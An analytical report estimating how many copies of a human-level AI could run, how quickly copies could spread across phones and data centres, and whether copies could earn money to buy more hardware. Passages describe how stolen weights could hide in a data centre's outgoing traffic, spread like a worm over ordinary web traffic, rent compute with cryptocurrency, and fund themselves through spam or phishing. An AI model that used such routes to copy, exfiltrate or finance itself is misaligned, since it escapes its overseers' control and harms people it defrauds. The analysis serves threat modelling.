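| Karnofsky, training run | 10³⁰ FLOP in total | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 317 million copies for a year |
| Epoch AI, brain | 10²⁵ FLOP a day | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 116,000 copies |
| Epoch AI, thinking speed | 19 trillion tokens a day | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million worker-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, software tasks | 19 trillion tokens a day | 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million worker-equivalents |
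| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion tokens a day | 50,000 to 5 million tokens a day | 2 to 200 million worker-equivalents |

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how fast each one writes, so the token estimates alone don't determine it. OpenAI's estimated 19 trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If every copy wrote 30 tokens a second, about 7.3 million could run at once. At 300 tokens a second, about 730,000 could run, doing the same total amount of work. Both figures assume that every chip now serving ChatGPT's users would run digital workers instead.

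### Why the answers differ

Karnofsky's estimate is far higher than the others mostly because he assumes the developer has much more computing power. The other estimates all use roughly the same chips, so they differ in how much computing power they assume each worker needs.

Epoch AI says the brain method gives a result about 500 times smaller than its own. But its published figures are 7 million for its own method and 116,000 for the brain method, a ratio of only about 60. Counting eight-hour days in both estimates removes a factor of three, which reduces the ratio to about 20.

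The remaining factor of 20 comes from the brain method's higher figure for the compute each worker needs. If 10²⁵ FLOP a day supports 7 million workers, each gets 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day, or 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s over eight hours. That is a twentieth of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s used in the brain method and half of the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that Karnofsky assumed. With Karnofsky's figure, the brain method would give 3.5 million worker-equivalents, well within Epoch AI's interval.

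This offers little reassurance, because the token method measures how many tokens GPT-5 uses on tasks it can do, and a human-level AI must also do the tasks GPT-5 can't. Epoch AI says that OpenAI could not replace 7 million employees, because current systems fail at many tasks however long they run. The number of tokens per task also varies a good deal. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest, while a debugging job can use a million.

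Chan and colleagues say their number assumes that an expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. All the token estimates depend on this assumption. If the first human-level AI needed a hundred times as much computation for each day's work, Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million would fall to 70,000.

### Do the models take up too much room?

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022) argued that making many copies of an AI would be hard, even though it is software. He wrote that the models of the time needed dozens of graphics chips just to hold their weights, and that later ones would need more.

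Large models still need a lot of chips. Even rounded to about 4 bits each, GPT-4's estimated 1.8 trillion weights would take up nearly a terabyte. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so one set of weights would occupy 13 of them.

But in a data centre, a second copy can share the first one's chips. If 480,000 H100s support 7 million worker-equivalents, each chip supports about 15 and a group of 13 supports nearly 200. After the first copy, the next couple of hundred add little cost until the chips run out of computing capacity or memory. So Barak's objection is a good one against running a single large model on somebody's desk, but it is much weaker against a company that wants to run millions of copies.

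His argument about memory has held up better. An employer wants a worker who remembers yesterday, last week and last year, and each copy needs its own record of these. GPT-3 could keep track of 2,048 tokens, or about three pages. Barak contrasted this with the diarist Claude Fredericks, who left around 65,000 pages, or some 44 million tokens at the same number of tokens per page. In a standard language model, computation grows with the square of the length of the text it processes, so 100 times as much text takes 10,000 times as much computation. Researchers have found designs whose computation grows more slowly. Still, Epoch AI notes that with long texts memory bandwidth usually becomes the limit, which would leave more of each chip's arithmetic capacity unused and reduce the number of copies that could run.

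Barak also made his own estimate of how many tokens it takes to simulate a person. People speak about 200 tokens a minute, or roughly 10,000 an hour. He raised this to between 100,000 and 1 million tokens an hour to allow for unspoken thought and for the need to make 10 to 100 attempts and keep the best. METR's tests of GPT-5 gave the same range three years later. The match may be luck because the numbers are so round, but he made his estimate before any model could do an hour of skilled work.

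He was less optimistic about how small the model could be. He guessed that replacing workers in a wide range of remote jobs would take at least 10 to 100 trillion weights. GPT-5 probably uses 50 to 300 billion for each token. If a human-level AI used 10 trillion, each token would take 33 to 200 times as much computation, and OpenAI's 2025 chips would support about 35,000 to 210,000 AI workers instead of 7 million.

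Barak's figures also show how unusual Karnofsky's training run is. Barak estimated that the cost of training GPT-3 would pay for running it 500 billion times, producing one token each time. At 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of simulated work, that is 500,000 to 5 million hours, or 250 to 2,500 years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. GPT-3 couldn't have done that work, but the total is still tiny compared with Karnofsky's 317 million years.

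### A billion in data centres

At 15 worker-equivalents per H100, a billion worker-equivalents would take about 69 million H100s. That is more than 60 times all the computing capacity OpenAI had in late 2025, including the chips it used for training and experiments.

The world's stock of AI chips is much larger than OpenAI's share. Suppose, for illustration, that in 2025 it was 20 times as large, or 22 million H100 equivalents. If all those chips did nothing but run copies, they would support about 320 million worker-equivalents. Supporting a billion would take roughly three times as many chips, again with no other use. Companies have been adding chips so fast that the world's stock might triple in about a year.

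Electricity is a separate problem. Data centres of all kinds now use about 50 GW on average, out of about 3.5 TW used worldwide.

| Power per copy | Power for a billion copies | Compared with data centres today |
|---|---|---|
| 5 W, like a busy phone | 5 GW | about a tenth |
| 50 W | 50 GW | about the same |
| 1 kW, like a small heater | 1 TW | about 20 times |

The middle row is close to what Epoch AI's median implies. An H100 draws up to 700 W, which is just under 50 W for each of the 15 worker-equivalents it runs. The rest of the server and the cooling might double that, though newer chips do more work per watt. A billion worker-equivalents would therefore need one or two times the power that all data centres use today. Even a company that had the chips would need years to build that many power stations and grid connections.

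The estimate's interval is so wide that it covers nearly everything in the table. At the top end, where 480,000 chips run 300 million workers, a billion workers would need 1.6 million H100s and just over 1 GW. At the bottom end, they would need 1.2 billion H100s drawing 840 GW, about a quarter of the world's electricity.

### A billion on phones

Several billion smartphones are in use, so a billion copies would need only a minority of them. But they would have to be good phones, and most have less memory than the iPhone 17 Pro. Only about 140 million devices run Gemini Nano.

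A phone that writes 30 tokens a second all day produces

30 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 million tokens

If one human working day equals 800,000 to 8 million tokens, each phone would do the work of 0.3 to 3 people. The conversion from thinking speed would instead give 11. Using the first range, a billion phones would supply 300 million to 3 billion workers, and the upper figure is about the size of the human workforce.

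No phone could run the AI continuously in somebody's pocket, because a phone battery holds roughly 15 watt-hours, enough for three hours at 5 W, and phones slow down when they get hot. A phone that ran it only while charging for eight hours each night would write 864,000 tokens a night, if it stayed cool, and contribute between 0.1 and 1.1 worker-equivalents.

The bigger problem with this calculation is that it treats a phone's tokens as equal to GPT-5's. A model that generates 30 tokens a second on a phone has about 3.7 billion weights, which take up about 2 GB, and uses around 7 billion FLOP per token. GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion. A billion phones running all day would produce 136 times as many tokens as OpenAI's chips did in 2025, but would do only about twice as much arithmetic. If a day of human-level work takes as much arithmetic as Epoch AI's median implies, a billion phones could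 do the work of about 13 million people.

Which of these numbers is more accurate depends on whether a human-level AI can fit in a few billion weights. If it can, each phone may do the work of one or more people, but otherwise the phones are of little use.

### How fast the numbers could grow

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's risks, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The AI he describes outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He writes that the resources used to train it could run millions of instances, based on the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each instance would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, except when waiting for other software or the physical world. He compares this to the sudden arrival of 50 million people.

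A million instances running around the clock at those speeds would do as many hours of thinking as 30 to 300 million people working eight-hour days. Fifty million is near the low end of that range. It is also about seven times Epoch AI's median for OpenAI in 2025, and two years of hardware growth could make up that difference if such an AI costs no more to run than GPT-5. But Amodei's system would be far more capable than GPT-5, and he gives no figure for its running cost.

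*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), combines three yearly growth rates. Hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, investment in hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. The product is about 11, which the report rounds down to 10. At that rate, a thousand copies would become 100 million in five years. After ten years, developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run now, which is more than the number of people alive.

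According to the report, even if AI stopped improving at roughly human level, developers could run "perhaps millions or more" copies within a few years, because the same model would keep getting cheaper to run and the stock of chips would keep growing.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give an even higher growth rate of 25 times a year. They multiply a tenfold yearly gain in effective training computation by a 2.5-fold gain in the computation available for running models. Their figure covers the total amount of AI thinking and counts improvements in ability as if they were extra workers, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast of the number of copies.

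A billion is 143 times the 7 million worker-equivalents of October 2025. Tenfold yearly growth would get OpenAI there in a little over two years, around the end of 2027. If algorithms stopped improving but hardware and investment kept growing, it would take nearly four years. Starting from 400,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, it would take about three and a half years at the faster rate and six at the slower one.

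Investment will probably be the first of the three factors to slow, since spending that grows 2.5 times a year would soon take up a large part of the economy. Genewein and colleagues also consider that case, and find that better hardware and algorithms alone would still make a given piece of AI work at least four times cheaper each year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Chan and colleagues expect that once AI does all the research, better software alone will let the same chips run 100 times as many AI researchers within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

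Instead of running more copies, developers could use these gains to run larger models, let each model think for longer, or do more research. Genewein and colleagues say that any of these would limit the number of copies. Users have tended to want the best model available, and the best models have become larger and produced longer outputs as computation has become cheaper. A human-level AI that cost a hundred times as much to run as GPT-5 would delay the billionth worker-equivalent by two years at the tenfold rate, or by about three and a half years if algorithms stopped improving.

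## How long would the copying take?

Building enough chips for a billion copies could take years. But if the AI fits on phones that people already own, copying it only requires sending each phone a file. How long that takes depends on the size of the file, the speed of the connections and how many machines will accept it.

### Eighty minutes on paper

Take a model with 2 GB of weights, about the size that a current phone runs well. A byte is eight bits, so the file is 16 billion bits, and a connection that carries 100 million bits a second (100 Mbit/s) delivers it in 160 seconds. Now there are two copies. If each sends the file to another machine, and every later copy does the same, the number of copies doubles every 160 seconds. Thirty doublings turn one copy into 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, so

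30 × 160 seconds = 4,800 seconds = 80 minutes

This is a lower bound for copying this way. It assumes that every machine is on, has room for the file, installs it instantly and uploads at full speed, and that no copy sends the file to a machine that already has it.

A cleverer method has an even lower bound. In the doubling scheme, a machine has to receive the whole file before it can pass any of it on, so most machines spend most of the 80 minutes waiting. File-sharing systems such as BitTorrent split the file into pieces, and a machine can pass on the first piece while it is still downloading the rest. Mundinger, Weber and Weiss, in *Optimal Scheduling of Peer-to-Peer File Dissemination*, worked out the shortest possible time for *N* machines with equal upload speeds and a file in *M* pieces. Counted in transfers of the whole file, it is

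1 + ⌊log₂ *N*⌋ ÷ *M*

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The source needs the time of one full transfer just to send out every piece once. At that point only the source and one other machine have the last piece, and the number of machines that have it can at most double each time they pass it on.

If the file is sent whole, the formula gives 30 transfers for a billion machines, which takes the same 80 minutes as before. If a 2 GB file is split into 8,000 quarter-megabyte pieces, the minimum falls to 1.004 transfers, or just under 161 seconds. The ideal schedule needs a central controller, but Mundinger and colleagues found that the time grows with *N* at a similar rate even when machines swap pieces at random.

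### What the internet can carry

That formula works only if the network between the machines never gets overloaded, which wouldn't be true for a billion machines at once. A billion copies of a 2 GB file come to 2 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, estimates the year's internet traffic at 7,300 exabytes over fixed lines and 1,500 over mobile networks, or about one exabyte an hour. The copies would therefore equal about two hours of the world's normal traffic, and delivering them in 161 seconds would take about 45 times the normal rate. The 80-minute scheme has much the same problem, because half of the copies travel in the last 160 seconds, at about 22 times the normal rate. If the world's networks could carry twice their usual load, the copying would take at least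 two hours.

Internet providers also give most customers much slower upload than download speeds, and the sender's upload speed usually limits how fast one phone can pass a file to another. SpeedOf.Me (2026), a speed-testing site, reports 48 Mbit/s down and 22 up for mobile devices in the first half of the year, and 92 down and 39 up for desktop computers. The gap is wider on some services, such as T-Mobile's home wireless service in the United States, which had a median download speed of 222.7 Mbit/s and a median upload speed of 18.1, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026). At those speeds, a customer could receive the 2 GB file in 72 seconds but would need nearly 15 minutes to send it on.

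| File and upload speed | One copy | A thousand copies | A million | A billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB at 100 Mbit/s | 160 seconds | 27 minutes | 53 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 2 GB at 39 Mbit/s (desktop) | 7 minutes | 1.1 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 2 GB at 22 Mbit/s (mobile) | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| 2 TB at 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 3.7 days | too few machines |
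| 2 TB at 39 Mbit/s | 4.7 days | 47 days | 95 days | too few machines |

A company that sends the file from its own servers avoids slow uploads. A phone downloading at 48 Mbit/s would get the file in under six minutes if the servers could keep up.

### Weights too big for a phone

The table's last two rows are closer to today's leading models. GPT-4's estimated 1.8 trillion weights, for example, would take up about 1.8 TB at one byte each. Few machines could hold a 2 TB file in memory. A file that size would fill the memory of at least 25 H100 chips. If the world had the equivalent of 22 million H100s in 2025 (the illustrative figure used earlier), they could hold at most 880,000 copies. Making that many would take nearly 20 doublings, or a little under four days at 1 Gbit/s.

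For a company running copies in its own data centres, the model's size hardly affects the copying time. Links between servers can run at 400 Gbit/s, which moves 2 TB in 40 seconds. Many copies can also share one set of weights, so most new copies don't need a transfer.

Size matters more if somebody, or the AI itself, tries to get the weights out. Uploading a single 2 TB copy over a typical desktop connection takes almost five days. A data centre's connection is much faster, and the file is less conspicuous there than its size suggests. OpenAI's models wrote an estimated 19 trillion tokens each day in late 2025, which is 76 TB of text at about four bytes per token. An extra 2 TB would have added less than 3% to one day's output. A strict limit on outgoing data could slow a theft down, but it has to allow for customers' traffic, which keeps growing.

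### Machines that can't or won't take the file

Google already delivers Gemini Nano, a model about the size of those that run on phones, to personal computers through its Chrome browser. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome runs a small test of the computer's graphics chip when a website or feature first requests the model. It then picks a larger or smaller version, or uses the main processor if that is good enough. Chrome downloads nothing if the machine fails these checks, and it resumes the download later if the connection drops.

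The requirements rule out many computers. Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026) lists at least 22 GB of free storage, an unmetered connection, and either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or 16 GB of ordinary memory with four processor cores. The file takes up only 3 to 4 GB.

The model may not stay on a computer once it has downloaded, either. Chrome deletes it when storage runs low, even if a program is using it, and an employer can switch the feature off on all its machines. Permission is also in dispute. In May 2026, users complained that Chrome had put the file on their computers without asking. Google replied that it had offered the model since 2024 and that in February it had begun adding a setting to remove it. Android Authority thought people who installed Chrome had probably given it general permission to download the files it needs, but that is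 much weaker than agreeing to run somebody else's AI all day.

### Running out of machines

Copying also slows down as the supply of free machines runs out. The standard model of this comes from the study of worms, programs that copy themselves across a network from one computer to the next without anybody's help. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) used it to describe Code Red, a worm that spread through web servers in July 2001. If *a* is the share of suitable machines that already have a copy, then

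d*a*/d*t* = *K* · *a* · (1 − *a*)

Here *K* is the number of new machines that each copy reaches per hour at the start. Each copy picks its targets at random, so the chance that a target is still free is 1 − *a*. Early on nearly every attempt finds a free machine, and growth is exponential. Once half the machines have a copy, half of the attempts are wasted, and at 99% only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The solution is the S-shaped logistic curve

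*a* = e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)) ÷ (1 + e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)))

where *T* is the time at which half the machines have a copy.

For an AI that starts on one of a billion machines and doubles every 160 seconds, *K* is about 15.6 per hour. The AI reaches half the machines after 80 minutes and 99% of them about 18 minutes later. So a shortage of free machines limits the final number of copies much more than it delays the copying. A company with a list of its customers' devices would avoid the slowdown at the end, because it wouldn't send the file to the same device twice.

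The model treats the number of suitable machines as fixed and leaves out repairs during the outbreak, firewalls and computers that people turn off at night. Repairs made a large difference to Code Red, whose *K* was about 1.8 on 19 July but only 0.7 when it started spreading again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues inferred that administrators had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in between. A worm that guesses addresses at random finds targets less often when there are fewer of them, so the repairs slowed Code Red's growth as well as reducing the number of servers it could infect.

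### The Slammer worm

The best-measured case of very fast copying is the Slammer worm, which began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a fix before the flaw became public, but many administrators hadn't installed it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. The worm infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

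At a steady 8.5 seconds per doubling, one copy would have become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. The real outbreak slowed after about three minutes, partly because the copies were competing for bandwidth. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes most of the disruption that followed, including cash-machine failures, to the volume of traffic, since the worm carried no instructions to do damage.

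Slammer spread so fast because it was tiny. The whole worm fitted into one packet of 404 bytes, and a 2 GB file is about five million times larger, so Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds is a poor guide to how fast an AI could spread.

The Slammer worm is a better guide to how fast people respond. Many sites had begun to block its packets within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. An AI that doubled every 160 seconds would have about 6 million copies after an hour, well under 1% of a billion. If it doubled every 12 minutes, at mobile upload speeds, it would have about 30. The same response would therefore come much earlier in the AI's spread than it did in Slammer's, if anyone had noticed the AI by then. But Slammer was easy to block because its packets went to a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that little else used. An AI could spread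 over ordinary web traffic, and blocking that would cut off everyone else too.

### Updates

A company that already has software on people's devices can send them new files quickly, without breaking in. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices, a Microsoft figure reported by CIO Dive. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, and computers that were offline throughout that time didn't get it. The update was a small configuration file, and nobody had to approve it.

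Phone updates are a closer comparison for copying an AI's weights because they can be gigabytes in size, and they spread much more slowly. Apple released iOS 26 in September 2025, and 66% of iPhones were running it after 150 days, according to the Apple figures in 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026). By 7 June, nearly nine months after the release, the share was 79%, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026). Both figures cover only iPhones that used the App Store on the day of the count.

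Moving the file takes very little of that time. In *Dissecting Apple's Meta-CDN during an iOS Update*, Blendin, Bendfeldt and colleagues (2018) studied the 2017 release of iOS 11, when Apple had up to an estimated billion devices to update. The devices they examined checked for new software every hour but downloaded it only when the owner told them to. Even though owners chose when to download, traffic from the content delivery companies Apple hired rose by 438% at one European internet provider, and some links filled up completely.

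The need for new hardware also slows copying. Google took more than two years to get Gemini Nano onto 140 million Android devices. In April 2026, it offered developers an early version of Gemini Nano's successor, which runs at full speed only on the latest AI chips from three manufacturers (Chou and Chang, 2026, *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*). Google planned to release the finished model on new devices later that year, so its spread will depend partly on how often people replace their phones.

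The copying could happen before anyone knows what the model can do. If a company had already shipped a human-level AI as an ordinary phone feature, the slow step of distributing it would be over, and a short message could set every copy to work. CrowdStrike's 78 minutes would then be a better estimate of the remaining time than Apple's nine months.

### What a new copy starts with

A new copy immediately has the original's trained skills, but not its passwords, accounts or any record of what it was working on, because those aren't stored in the weights.

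Whoever makes the copy can also send the records. A million tokens of notes (about 750,000 words) take up roughly 4 MB, which a phone can upload in a second and a half. Reading them is harder, since even 64,000 tokens did not fit in the iPhone's working memory.

Access doesn't multiply with the number of copies. Two copies with the same password can both log in to a bank account, but they share the same money. A service may also lock an account that thousands of machines try to use at once. A billion copies with the same notes would all start the same job unless something gave them different jobs.

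The copies also start to differ as soon as they begin work. If one learns something useful, it can send the others a note, but sharing a change to its weights takes much more data. Chrome downloads the entire model again for every new version, because weights can change so much that working out the differences would be slow. For a billion copies of a 2 GB model, each new version would require moving another 2 exabytes. Google also uses add-on weights, which adapt the model to a single job such as proofreading, and Chrome can replace those without downloading the main model again. But each add-on works with only one version of the model, so a new version needs new add-ons.

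## Could copies earn the money to buy or rent more hardware?

A population of copies could finance its own growth if each copy earned more than it cost to run. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that an AI agent can support itself only if its expected revenue at least equals the combined cost of inference, outside tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. An agent that just breaks even can keep running, but it needs a surplus to pay for more copies.

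### From surplus to doubling time

Let *P* be the cost of adding one copy, *w* what a copy earns in a day and *c* what it costs to run for a day. A copy that saves its whole surplus can pay for another after

*T* = *P* ÷ (*w* − *c*) days

The new copy does the same, so the population doubles every *T* days. If the copies pool their savings and spend them immediately, then d*N*/d*t* = *N*(*w* − *c*)/*P*, and the doubling time falls to 0.69 *T*. Machines also break, so a copy whose machine lasts *L* days adds to the population only if *T* is shorter than *L*.

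Freelance rates give a rough value for *w*. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. According to Scale AI, one of its developers, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, or $17.39 an hour.

For the phone case, suppose that a human-level AI fits on a second-hand phone that costs $200, and that the phone does one worker-equivalent of work a day. At 5 W and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about 2 cents a day. (The phone and electricity prices are assumptions.)

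In the data-centre case, the copy rents an H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the mid-October price, which comes to about $66 a day. If the provider wants 30 days' rent in advance, *P* is about $1,970. The blogger caseymilkweed estimated in *Compute as People* that an H100 takes half an hour to do an hour of expert work, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, a day's rent buys 48 hours of expert work.

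| Share of work that clients accept and pay for | Phone, bought | H100, rented |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | doubles in 1.4 days | doubles in 2.6 days |
| 16% | doubles in 9 days | doubles in 29 days |
| 5% | doubles in 29 days | loses money |

The phone column assumes that the AI fits on a phone. If a day of human-level work instead takes as much arithmetic as Epoch AI's median for GPT-5 implies, a phone could do only about 1.3% of a person's job. At a 16% acceptance rate, the phone would take two years to earn back its price.

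The H100 column is sensitive to small changes. EconoTimes also gives a median advertised rent of $3.53 an hour, which would raise the 29 days to 51. The estimate of work per hour is even less certain. It assumes that an hour of human work takes half an hour of chip time, because the paid model use for that work cost about $6, half the hourly price of an H100 on Amazon's cloud. At $2.74 an hour, $6 buys more than two hours on the chip. The break-even acceptance rate is therefore 8% if the half-hour estimate is right, and 35% if the copy has to spend the full $6.

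### What AI agents have earned so far

The best measured acceptance rate lies between those two figures. When *Remote Labor Index* (2025) appeared, human evaluators judged that the best agent had completed under 3% of the benchmark's 240 projects as well as the paid professional had. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

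That is fast progress, but the test is easier than earning a living. Each project comes with a clear brief, while a freelancer has to find clients, agree terms and handle complaints. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. A freelancer who disappointed five out of six clients would soon stop getting work. The 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600, but a few expensive ones account for much of the money, so an agent that passes mostly the cheap ones earns less than 16% of the total.

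Agents have also run businesses, at first simulated ones. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), language models ordered stock, set prices and managed a vending machine over many simulated days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, against $844 for the one person who tried it. But in its worst run it finished with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. A population of copies could tolerate such failures better than a single shopkeeper could, because the successful copies would pay for new ones and the failed ones would stop running. This advantage would be smaller if all the copies made the same mistake at the same time, which is a real possibility when they share the same weights.

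Making money from real customers has been harder. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, set up a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office and put a Claude model in charge. The business lost money at first, partly because staff talked the model into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave another Claude-based agent, Luna, $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with a rent of $7,500 a month. Reports of the result conflict. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* put the shop "down $62,000" after four months, while etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported just over $60,000 still in hand after five. One of them may have confused the money lost with the money left. The etailment article also reported sales of about $20,000 and an Anthropic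 bill of about the same size, so the shop's takings would have covered only inference, and none of the $37,500 in rent over five months. Luna also charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, which probably hurt sales.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm did no better in its first month. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, including money for 3,000 rubber gloves. A member of Andon Labs' staff thought that the agent, which ran on Google's Gemini, forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its working memory. Some of the spending was on setup, though, and a shop or café is an awkward test for software because rent and wages are much larger than the cost of the AI.

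Copies would probably rely more on purely digital income, but there is little evidence about how much they could earn that way. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who said his agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate, a $200 phone would pay for itself in a week, if a copy running on it could do the same work and there were enough demand for another 2,000 posts.

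### Populations that already pay their own way

AI agents on Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, issue cryptocurrency tokens to fund themselves. An agent may produce two "children" once its token reaches a market value of 500,000, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes some lines of agents surviving there and others dying out. But the money comes from people speculating on the tokens. Qu and colleagues note that most such agents depend on this one source of income, so a change in a platform's rules could shut them down.

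*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) tested servers that use their earnings to rent more servers. They share media files and follow fixed rules, without a language model. Each server rents its own machine for €98 a month, holds a Bitcoin wallet and starts another server when it has enough money. The researchers ran the real program with simulated payment and hosting services.

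In one simulated run, the first server received €10,000 and no later income. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, then stopped growing, and the last server expired on day 153. The same €10,000 would have kept a single server going for eight and a half years, but replication spread the money over more machines and used it up sooner.

In the other run, the simulation paid the servers an income of ten times their rent, though about half the payments got lost. The fleet had between 40 and 80 servers for most of 510 days, and it stayed that small because the researchers cut off the income whenever the fleet reached 60. Each server inherited a "caution" setting that determined how much money it kept in reserve, with small random changes to the setting each time. While income flowed, the less cautious servers reproduced about 50% faster, and they didn't die any sooner when it stopped. A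 population of copies whose settings could vary might drift towards aggressive growth in the same way, without anyone planning it.

### Crime as income

An agent that can't cover its costs legally might do so illegally. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise revenue could find that spam or phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended that. They expect safety training to make this less likely but not rule it out.

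Criminal income raises *w* but doesn't change the rest of the equation. At $2.74 an hour, a billion dollars a year rents about 42,000 H100s, which would run some 600,000 worker-equivalents at Epoch AI's median. A billion worker-equivalents would need 69 million H100s, and renting those would cost about $1.7 trillion a year, more than 1% of the world's economic output. If copies tried to steal that much every year, banks and police forces would probably make stopping them their main priority.

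If the AI fits on a phone, the cost is much lower. A billion phones at $200 each would cost $200 billion to buy and around $7 billion a year in electricity to run. Thieves might instead take over other people's devices.

### Cheaper work, dearer machines

Freelance rates would have to fall if enough copies offered to work, but the doubling times in the table assume that rates stay the same. At $17.39 an hour, a billion phones each doing one worker-equivalent of work would earn $51 trillion a year, roughly two fifths of world output. Qu and colleagues expect self-supporting agents to push wages down well before that, first in routine remote programming.

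Copies on small hardware could cover their costs at much lower pay. If a phone lasts two years, it costs about 29 cents a day including electricity, so pay could fall from $139 a day to 29 cents, a factor of nearly 500, before a copy stopped covering its costs. A copy on a rented H100 would break even after pay fell by a factor of 13. If, for illustration, pay halves with each tenfold increase in copies from the point where they begin to affect the market, the number of copies could grow from that point by a factor of about 4,600 on H100s and nearly 800 million on phones before pay no longer covered their costs.

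But the copies would compete with everyone else who had the same AI. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* has listed an older gaming card, the RTX 3060, for as little as 2.7 cents an hour, or 65 cents a day. An AI that fits on a phone could presumably run on that card too. If anyone could rent one and sell its work, the price of a day's work would fall towards 65 cents, and a copy would need more than ten months to earn the price of a $200 phone. At that rate, the thirty doublings needed to go from one copy to a billion would take 26 years.

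The card's owner might notice how valuable it had become and raise the rent instead. Which happens depends on how scarce suitable machines are. If they are plentiful, as phones are, customers get most of the gain through cheap work. If they are scarce, as H100s are, most of the gain goes to the chips' owners, and a copy that rents has little left to reinvest. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman said that people with the skills such an AI would have could command millions of dollars a year. The rent on a chip that did their work would soon rise above $2.74 an hour.

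Rents have already been rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases during 2026 of 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, citing figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Copies that bought hardware instead would also face higher prices. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, cost about $8,565 at launch in March 2025 and now sells for $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The doubling time is proportional to *P*, so it would have grown by 87% for copies that bought those cards.

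Part of the cause is a shortage of memory chips, which the research firm TrendForce expects to last through 2027. Manufacturers are making more of the specialised memory that AI servers use, which leaves less for other buyers, including phone makers. Second-hand phones have the advantage of already containing memory, but their price would also rise once copies began buying them in bulk.

Chip production would also limit the number of copies. Shulman estimated that factories made tens of millions of advanced graphics chips in 2023. A population of copies that doubled every 29 days would go from one chip to ten million in less than two years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the factories did, even if nobody else wanted the chips.

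### Who would sell to a copy?

Most large cloud companies expect a person or a firm to pay the bill, and an AI has no identity documents. *The Agent Economy* (2026) cites the companies' demand for human payment methods as a reason to build separate markets where agents pay for computing with cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues list services that already sell model access or server time for cryptocurrency, and the hosting company that Dogariu and Pouwelse imitated takes Bitcoin. A copy could rent a few machines this way, but these sellers would need a great many data-centre chips to support millions of copies.

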